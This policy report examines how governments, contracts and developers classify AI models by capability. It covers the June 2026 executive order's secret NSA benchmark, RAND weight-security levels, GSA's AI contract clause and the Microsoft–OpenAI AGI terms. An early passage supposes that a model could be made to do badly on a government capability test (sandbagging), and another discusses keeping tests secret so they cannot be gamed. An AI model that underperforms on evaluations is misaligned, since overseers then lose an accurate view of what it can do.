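Researchers could check whether companies understate their models' abilities by comparing the companies' published descriptions with independent test scores from before and after June 2026. If the argument is right, descriptions should have become milder relative to the scores, and more so for cyberattacks than for abilities that nobody has tried to control. It would also be a sign if companies published fewer dangerous-capability tests, or if internal drafts showed that lawyers had removed findings. Researchers would have to allow for new reporting laws that took effect in the same period.

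The 2026 cases are far too few to show whether developers' public warnings attract controls. Testing this would require comparing models with similar scores, some from developers who had warned the public and some from developers who had not, to see which ones the government restricted. Amazon's report led to the shutdown of a model made by a company it had invested in. If other firms respond by keeping jailbreaks to themselves, disclosures should fall even though the models are no harder to jailbreak.

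In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Helen Toner of CSET proposes assessing the most capable models inside each company every quarter or so, whether or not the company has released them. A developer would then gain little by understating what its model can do, though it might still gain by having the model do badly on the test.

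## How does capability enter security guidance and government testing?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The order created a category, "covered frontier models", for models with advanced hacking abilities. It directs officials to set a capability threshold, but the threshold is classified. The Commerce Department's letters set no threshold, and neither does most of the main public guidance on protecting and testing AI models.

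### What section 3 of the order requires

Section 3 gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

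The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* doesn't mention training compute, revenue or intended use as a test, so on paper it is closer to pure capability-based classification than any of the laws described so far. But it is narrower than President Biden's 2023 order because its benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model that could help a novice make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

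The second task was to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it before the public. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the model is released to those partners. If the example company planned to give its model to selected banks on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January.

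An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases.

The order states that section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court to dispute its model's label.

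The ability that makes a model worth reviewing also makes it useful for defending a network. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the classified process seems intended to produce the definition. The firm notes that officials have no deadline for answering a developer's question and only have to share their assessments "as appropriate". In the EU, a developer knows the threshold in advance and can contest the label.

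### What is known of the August framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials presented the final version to a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia, but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have been working largely from memory. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

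Outsiders know the definition only through people briefed on the meetings, who told Axios that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If these accounts are right, the definition differs from the order in several ways. "State-of-the-art" is a relative test, so a model could leave the category as its competitors improve, even if it could still break into the same systems. "National security risk" could cover more than hacking. And "closed-source" depends on how the developer releases the model, not on what the model can do.

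A month later, one source told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers they would know when they were making a new frontier model. The September article, another Axios *Scoop* (2026), lists how to define covered models among the open questions. The classified benchmark may be much more precise, but the companies' description does little to help developers plan.

Reports differ slightly on which open-weight models the framework excludes. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for models made by US companies, while Axios reports that the framework excludes open models in general. The difference may be small in practice, because a voluntary scheme was never likely to attract Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), describes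 the framework as a way to cooperate before release and restrictions on Chinese models as a separate fight. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

The example company's model has the sort of hacking ability the order was written for, but it would apparently fall outside the framework because the company publishes the weights. The same model might be covered if the company kept them private. People who download an open model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. The exemption therefore makes little sense as a judgement about danger and more sense as a choice to encourage American open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

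Some open-weight developers would rather be included. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model, and that some worry customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

Nolan and Axios also report that companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and that the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access during the review. This could mean that a developer's own staff can't freely use the model while officials test it. Several parts of the administration take part in the review.

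It is unclear how much of this was operating by the end of the summer. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

### The case for secrecy and against it

The order classifies the benchmarking process, and officials treat the threshold as classified too. Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework is unclassified but unpublished. Withholding the framework needs a separate justification from classifying the process and the threshold.

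Secrecy is easiest to defend for the test questions. Keeping them secret makes the test harder to game, and a list of everything the NSA tests for could help attackers or reveal the agency's own capabilities. The case for keeping the threshold secret is less clear. A developer would learn little from a score on an unseen test, but officials could describe the level of ability they have in mind. OpenAI publishes such a description of its Critical level, but not the tests behind its classification.

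The administration has offered hardly any argument for the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". A Semafor columnist was less concerned and suspected that the government did not yet have much to hide. That would explain the silence, but it would also mean that the government was asking companies to cooperate with a process that barely existed.

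The main complaint is that developers lack notice of the rules. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by asking the government, as *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* observes. A company that missed the August briefing may not know enough to ask, and people in the industry told Semafor that such companies might not opt in. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) raises the worry that secrecy favors the companies that know the rules, which are mostly large, and reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

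Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants stronger federal rules, called the framework the rulebook for keeping companies from endangering people, and argued that it can't work if only the companies have read it. Without seeing the framework, the public can't tell whether officials set the threshold too high or apply it equally to companies the president likes and dislikes.

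*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. The government would still make the final decision. Outside assessment could catch errors without exposing the benchmark, but it would not give developers better notice.

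The NSA also wants to use the models it judges. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and the NSA has been trying out a version of Mythos. Using the models gives the agency unusual expertise, but it might also give it a reason to want early access for its own purposes.

Some government test results used to be public. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder reports that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by the time it signed the last three agreements, some of them on unreleased models or versions with weaker safeguards. It published its assessments of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so anyone could see how the government compared them with American ones. In June 2026, after reports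 that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to allow publication where possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), Budd supports the NSA's role but argues that open findings help other researchers.

Other governments are building their own testing capacity. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Security Institute, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reads as a shift towards understanding what frontier models can do. A testing institute can begin work without a legal category, because it needs one only when somebody attaches consequences to its results.

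### Does the scheme work as a licence?

The order creates no legal licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the order could not have created one, because it cites no statute that would support it, and that courts would quickly block a permit system without such backing. Companies can decline to submit a model, which the Congressional Research Service counts as a weakness because the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out.

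Developers that refuse to take part may still get the label, however. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, wrote that they "can decline the program" but "can't decline the label". This is probably overstated for an unreleased model, because the NSA can hardly test a model it can't access. Once a model is on sale, the agency can test it like any other customer. The label carries no duties under the order, but it could matter elsewhere. Wilson Sonsini considers a covered frontier model "a strong candidate" for export controls, which the clause denying a licence doesn't mention. The firm also points out that the president can still demand information from companies about technology with national security implications, a power the Biden administration used to collect reports on AI models.

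Those who call the scheme a licence mostly cite what happened after the order. Two weeks after the Commerce Department's first letter to Anthropic, OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6, as the government had requested, to partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does, because every developer has seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government.

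The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of the president, but people outside the left share its view. That same month, *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay on the Foundation for American Innovation's site, called the order an involuntary preapproval system. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly describes decisions about who may use these models as moving out of open politics.

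The GPT-5.6 episode also shows how officials may classify models in practice. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This is a kind of capability test that uses a named model as the yardstick. It is easy to understand, but as with any relative test, someone has to decide how similar to Mythos a model must be, and on which tasks.

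A licence differs from a request in what happens when a company refuses. That difference remains untested, because there is no well-documented case of a developer rejecting a request under the framework and releasing a covered model anyway. OpenAI may have cooperated over GPT-5.6 because it feared export controls, but it may also have wanted more time for safety checks or good relations with its largest potential customer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", which suggests the company would not have chosen it.

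The strongest evidence that the scheme works as a licence is an Axios article of 6 December, reposted as interstice's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). It reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and describes the NSA's role as resembling "a secret regulatory regime". This evidence is also the hardest to check, because the article does not name the models, identify the legal power that officials used or give the benchmark results. The article also reports that officials asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption, and that it is unclear whether all three did. If officials can reject a model and the developer then withholds it, the scheme works as a licence for that developer, regardless of section 3. The request to pause work looks more like persuasion, because some of the companies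 may have ignored it.

Supporters of government review also object to this arrangement, mainly because of its hidden criteria and unchecked discretion. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow court review. A published threshold would address only part of their objection.

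### Security levels for model weights

Guidance on protecting a model tends to classify the attacker rather than the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, sets out the best-known scheme. It has five security levels (SLs), each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop. RAND gives an example budget and amount of time for each attacker. The last column shows how Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework matches the levels to its own capability thresholds.

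| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Illustrative resources | Google DeepMind threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Days and up to $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, weeks, up to $10,000 | First uplift levels for weapons and cyberattacks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, months, up to $1 million | Substantial acceleration of AI research |
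| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Automation of AI research |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | None |

A security level alone doesn't indicate how dangerous a model is, since a company could protect even a spam filter to SL4. A developer's safety framework connects the two by stating which capabilities would make theft harmful enough to justify protecting the model against more capable thieves. Google DeepMind recommends more protection for a model that can automate AI research than for one that gives some help with weapons, partly because a thief could use the first to build more powerful models.

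Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard also specifies which attackers it is meant to stop. These include criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations. Two companies that agree about a model's abilities can therefore protect it differently if they expect different attackers to try to steal it.

The RAND levels have an almost unavoidable weakness. They describe attackers by people, time and money, but AI changes what attackers can do with those resources, as RAND's own later hacking tests showed. One person with $10,000 and a few weeks is probably a more serious threat now than in 2024. A developer that wants to stay at SL2 may therefore have to improve its defences even if its own model hasn't changed.

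For an open-weight model, the security levels matter only while the developer is training it and deciding whether to publish it. After release, anyone can download the weights, so nobody needs to steal them.

### What NIST and the cyber agencies define

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent of CAISI, addressed dangerous capabilities directly in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft, of January 2025, takes the term "dual-use foundation model" from Executive Order 14110, which was revoked that month. Because the guidance was voluntary, it could remain in use after the revocation, but the order that defined its central term was no longer in force.

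NIST's draft advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect its weights, measure the risk before release and watch for misuse afterwards. Its appendices cover chemical and biological misuse and cyberattacks. The draft names these subjects but sets no score or amount of uplift at which a model becomes too dangerous. Developers decide how much risk to accept, as they do under the company frameworks, and the draft encourages them to consider what a model adds to the tools people already have.

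Another NIST project classifies AI by use. In 2025 NIST proposed AI supplements to its SP 800-53 catalogue, with separate versions for organisations that use generative AI, fine-tune predictive models or run AI agents. Organisations running agents would start from the same supplement however capable their agents were.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similarly broad approach in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which it published with CISA and agencies from other countries in November 2023. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of all AI systems, not just frontier models. They do not define a dangerous capability, and don't need to, because their purpose is to protect AI systems from attackers. For example, a hospital's image classifier can leak patient data even if it has no hacking ability.

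*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA's AI Security Center published with CISA, the NCSC and other partners in 2024, is for organisations that run AI systems built by somebody else, particularly in high-threat, high-value environments. Its scope is defined by deployment setting, and it sets no capability threshold. It covers the protection of model weights, but has no separate tier for models that are themselves good at attacking computers. The NSA does have a capability threshold, but it isn't public.

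The NCSC uses "frontier AI" in its 2025 assessment of how AI will affect cyber threats up to 2027. It warns that keeping pace with frontier capabilities will be critical to resisting attacks, but sets no threshold for deciding which models count. A forecast doesn't need a threshold because nobody's duties depend on it, but a contract or statute would.

One definition of "frontier" can be traced with some confidence to the British government, which defined frontier AI for its 2023 AI summit as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Center for American Progress uses the same wording in 2026 to describe covered frontier models. RAND's 2024 report has a close variant. The EU AI Act also has "match or exceed", but such a short phrase is weaker evidence of borrowing. The White House order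 doesn't contain the British definition, and the reported framework has only the looser "state-of-the-art". The Center's description may therefore be a fair guess at what the administration means, but it isn't the definition the NSA applies.

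## What do procurement contracts actually classify?

Government contracts classify AI mainly by the data it handles, the decisions it feeds into and where its maker is based. The main US purchasing rules and the EU's model clauses set no dangerous-capability threshold like those in company safety frameworks. Some private contracts come closer to classifying AI by capability. Microsoft and OpenAI made part of their partnership depend on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and AI companies reserve some of their strongest models for vetted customers.

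### What triggers the GSA clause

The General Services Administration's clause 552.239-7001, in force since 19 October 2026, applies when a large language model is a material feature of what the government buys and government data passes through it. Chatbots, agents and document tools with a built-in model can all qualify, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause is "self-deleting", so it has no effect in a contract where the supplier uses a model only on its own systems, even if a contracting officer includes it.

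If a federal agency's programmers paste government code into the example company's coding assistant, the clause applies because of the code, even if the model is too weak to find a single security flaw. The company would have the same duties if the agency bought the CV screener and used it on government personnel files.

The definition of "large language model" doesn't set a level of skill either, only a type of output. GSA took its March definition from a 2025 executive order, which describes a generative model trained on "vast, diverse datasets" that can answer prompts in natural language. In June GSA extended the definition to the technical environment in which the model runs, as the law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), so the term then covered a system as well as a model.

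### From the March draft to the final text

GSA rewrote the clause twice. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the first two drafts, and Will reports the later changes.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which a language model will process government data, with two exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
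| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of models from US companies free of foreign control | Foreign-control terms remain, but contractors need not pass them on for fully open models and open-source components |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
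| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles", with diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma | The principles without that example | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective |
| Cost of removing the AI if the government ends the contract for cause | No cap | Capped, after notice and a chance to fix the fault | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The June draft exempted models built into everyday products, such as word-processing or navigation software, and models that were incidental to the purchase. Both examples come from the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which GSA had cited in March for its definition of an AI system. The final text expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, so a word processor can now fall within the clause if its language model is a material feature.

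One March provision could have weakened the safeguards that companies attach to dangerous capabilities. It gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA said this did not require retraining the model or altering its weights. A supplier could therefore have kept refusals trained into the model, but might have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked questions about viruses or software flaws. Several companies rely on such filters once a model reaches a capability threshold.

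Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the March draft alongside the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the department reportedly demanded to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". The similar wording and timing suggest a connection, but they don't prove that GSA took the phrase from the dispute. GSA removed the ban on refusals in June and limited the licence to each contract's purpose.

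### The boundary of government data

Because the clause depends on data, much of the argument over it concerned what counts as the government's data. The June draft covered prompts, documents, answers, logs and metadata. It excluded technical records, such as token counts and processing times, unless they contained "government usage context", a term it did not define.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, explained why the missing definition mattered. A supplier can keep a promise not to train on an agency's data and still learn from how the agency uses the product. A spike in activity, or a feature that staff use repeatedly, may reveal the agency's priorities. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, Tillipman (2026) proposed three questions. Does the record exist because the government used the system under the contract?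 Does it reveal how the government works? If no single record does, do the records together support a "material inference" about the government's nonpublic "activities, workloads, priorities, or methods"?

The final definition contains almost the same questions and repeats the last four nouns in the same order. Tillipman had presented the test to GSA at a public listening session in July. The definition, which concerns data, is one of the best-documented cases of borrowed wording in AI contracting.

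### Suppliers, open models and vendor terms

More than 75 organisations and individuals commented on the June draft. Many complained that it placed duties on companies that could not carry them out. Nvidia argued that the publisher of an open model might never receive government data or have any relationship with the government. Such a publisher couldn't meet the flow-down terms, so the draft would in effect have excluded its models from federal contracts. Palantir, which supplies platforms that run other companies' models, objected to being responsible for models it did not control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, also called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable.

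GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final text removed the four supplier roles and defined a subcontractor as a firm that supplies goods or services for the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. A developer that only puts weights online is therefore not a subcontractor. A subcontractor must accept the clause if it designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors the AI. The main contractor must use best efforts to vet these subcontractors, keep evidence of this and report a material violation within 72 hours.

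The final text still distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, whose code and data are also public. The main contractor must pass on the terms about origin and foreign control for an open-weight model, such as the example company's, but not for a fully open one. GSA may have reasoned that anyone can check a fully open model for foreign interference, whereas published weights reveal little about how a developer trained them. The distinction isn't based on ability, since a fully open model could be better at hacking than an open-weight one.

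The clause also takes precedence over the supplier's policies, terms of service and click-through agreements. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explains why resellers objected to the same rule in June. A reseller that accepts the government's terms still needs the model's developer to cooperate, and the developer's standard contract may forbid what the government wants. For example, the June draft required contractors to certify within 30 days of the award whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws, information that developers don't usually give their customers. The Coalition asked for protection from liability where a developer refused to help.

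Contractors must also report some changes to the model within seven days, including those that materially increase bias, weaken safety guardrails or make the model perform worse. Will mentions no duty to report that a model has become more capable. If an update left the coding assistant's guardrails alone but made it much better at breaking into computers, the company would apparently not have to report it under this term.

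GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, an exception to its purchasing regulations that it can apply before completing a formal rulemaking. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent, so its definitions may change again.

### Neutrality and high-impact uses

The neutrality terms apply to the model itself, but they concern how it answers rather than how much it can do. President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users seek facts and that do not favour "ideological dogmas". In December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, directed agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to apply these principles to their purchasing.

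The order's wording then spread through contracts almost unchanged. GSA's March draft repeated the order's instruction to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", and the final clause still has it. The final text removed most references to "unbiased AI principles". Tillipman greeted that change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. Suppliers have the same difficulty with the phrase as developers have with "significant" uplift, because neither term comes with a measure.

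The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the memo gives purchasing staff three templates: one for choosing which documents to demand, one for solicitations and one for the contract. Compliance with the White House principles is mandatory, but staff can adapt the language to the "context and risk level" of a purchase. Suppliers close to the model's original developer are expected to provide more information than those further down the chain. Harper does not describe any requirement that depends on a capability threshold.

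OMB's main risk category depends on how an agency uses AI. Memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The category covers AI with such effects on critical infrastructure or on access to jobs, housing, credit or public services. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

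If an agency relied on the CV screener to reject applicants, that would be a high-impact use of AI. Giving its programmers the coding assistant would not be, unless the assistant's output controlled something like a power grid. The Biden administration's earlier categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI also depended on use. The next administration merged them into one category but still classified AI by how it is used.

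OMB's categories enter contracts through paperwork requirements. GSA's March draft required suppliers to provide, on request, whatever the government needed to complete the impact assessment in M-25-21. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, bars suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's consent. GSA's ban on training with government data follows the same policy, and its March draft cited M-25-22 for the term "American AI systems".

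### Defence purchases

Congress used two other bases for classification in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it acquires, covering threats such as theft, tampering and poisoned training data. Its definition of covered AI includes the systems the department buys and their components, such as source code, model weights and the methods used to develop them, so a modest image classifier is covered along with a frontier model. The standards are supposed to reflect risk, so officials can still demand more protection for the most capable models.

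Section 1532 of the same act requires the Pentagon to keep certain AI out of its systems. It names the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its backer, the investment firm High Flyer, and also covers AI from other developers linked to countries such as China and Russia. This entity-based classification depends on nationality and ownership rather than size, so it excludes a weak DeepSeek model but not a much more dangerous American one.

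The act mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a section that sets up a committee to study where advanced AI is heading and what the Pentagon should do about it. The section gives contractors no test for whether their product is AGI and attaches no purchasing duties to the label.

### The EU's model clauses

European public bodies can use model contractual clauses that a network of procurement specialists, supported by the European Commission, updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a fuller version for systems that are high-risk under the AI Act and a lighter version for other systems. A city buying the CV screener would need the fuller version because recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. It could use the lighter version for the coding assistant, although both run on the same model, which has systemic-risk status.

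The fuller version turns the Act's requirements into promises to the buyer. The supplier agrees to manage risks, govern its training data, keep technical documents and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The clauses are voluntary, and they leave price, liability and most intellectual property to the rest of the contract.

The clauses started from terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for buying algorithmic systems, before the Commission had proposed the AI Act. The drafters later fitted the clauses to the Act's categories, so the classification comes from the Act.

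### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI used a capability threshold to divide commercial rights. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence covered OpenAI's technology only up to AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

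An early declaration of AGI would have let OpenAI keep its best technology from Microsoft, while Microsoft would have gained if no declaration ever came. The charter's definition left much room for dispute because it doesn't specify which work counts or how to compare a system with people. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for its early investors. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it depends on the company's business as much as on what its models can do.

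The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI, with safety guardrails. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

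Two other terms in the 2025 deal resemble the categories in AI laws. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI could also release open-weight models that met "requisite capability criteria". The companies did not publish the thresholds or the criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether they resemble those in any law or safety framework.

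In April 2026 the companies announced a further amendment that made AGI much less important. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total cap, however far its technology advances. The companies had replaced a capability trigger with fixed dates and a payment cap. Even if AGI can be defined, these terms make planning easier because they don't depend on a panel's verdict about a disputed concept.

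### Access for vetted customers

Companies' capability thresholds affect customers most directly through access terms. In February 2026 OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Users can verify their identity to do security work that the standard safeguards might block, and companies can apply for their teams. Approved users are still prohibited from stealing data, making malware or attacking systems without permission.

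OpenAI first classifies a model by capability, using its own framework. Its access terms then classify customers and uses. An online bookshop and a firm that tests bank security could pay for the same model and get different functions, because OpenAI has checked the security firm and knows what it intends to do.

Anthropic made a similar distinction when it released Fable 5 to the public and reserved Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI also applied the approach to biology in April 2026, when it released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, initially only to organisations it had approved. The companies chose these restrictions themselves, although under the executive order of June 2026 the government can also help select the first users of a covered model.

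Terms can also pass through an intermediary. DataRobot, which sells a platform that includes other companies' models, binds its customers to the model makers' terms as though they had bought from the makers directly. Its *AI Policy* (2026) lists Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy among them. This is a private counterpart of the GSA flow-down, except that the conditions start with the developer and end with the customer. The terms mostly prohibit uses, such as building a weapon, and don't describe how well the model could help with them.

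### Which wording has spread

The routes are easiest to establish where a contract cites its source or repeats a long phrase.

| Wording in contracts | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and neutrality | Executive order of July 2025, through OMB and GSA to the Pentagon | Strong: repeated phrases and citations |
| "Government usage context" | Tillipman's test | Strong: near-identical wording after she proposed it to GSA |
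| Open-source component | NIST's SP 800-53 | Strong: GSA cites it |
| High-risk AI | EU AI Act | Strong: the drafters wrote the clauses to fit the Act |
| AGI | OpenAI's charter | Fairly strong, but most of the contract is not public |
| Restricted cyber access | OpenAI's safety framework | Strong for OpenAI: it launched the programme with its first High model |

Uplift to novices, catastrophic risk and general training-compute thresholds do not appear in GSA's March draft or among the definitions GSA added to the final text. The OMB and EU categories do not depend on them either. Dangerous-capability terms have therefore spread into some developers' access terms, but mostly not into the contracts that governments write.

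Ordinary contracts contain little AI-specific wording. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed more than a thousand AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. The study did not count capability clauses separately, so it can't show that the contracts had none.

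For private buyers, Squire Patton Boggs' *What GCs Should Consider for US AI Deployment in 2026* recommends terms on data, ownership, audits, prohibited uses and liability. It also suggests a "circuit breaker" that pauses a system if it acts unpredictably, becomes too risky or falls below a minimum level of performance. That last condition is a kind of capability threshold, but it addresses buyers' usual worry that a product will do too little, whereas the thresholds in safety frameworks are for models that can do too much.

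The difference probably reflects who is harmed. An agency that buys a coding assistant is harmed directly if the supplier leaks its code. But the agency's contract is of little help if a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital, because it is the developer, not the agency, that can restrict the criminal's access.

Capability wording could still spread quickly if one large buyer adopted it. Tillipman expects other agencies to use GSA's clause as a template. States often buy through cooperative agreements, in which one state negotiates a contract that others can adopt without running their own competition. GSA can also already test for dangerous capabilities without defining them, because it can run automated assessments of a model for "safety" and "other factors determined by the Government". It can suspend the model's use at any time.

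## What do earlier classifications of technology show?

Officials set legal thresholds for powerful technology long before they applied any to AI. The United States restricted exports of computers by speed and of encryption by key length, and it agreed with other countries to limit missiles by range and payload. No single number could define the risky cases for hacking tools and dangerous pathogens, so rule-makers tried to describe what the software or the experiment does. Governments have since revised or reinterpreted all five sets of rules, some many times.

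### Computers

In 1992 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export any computer rated above 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, explains that the unit indicated raw speed, not how well a machine ran a given application. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) says fast computers could help a country simulate nuclear explosions or manage a battlefield. The control looked practical at first because there had been only a few supercomputers in the world, and US firms had made almost all of them.

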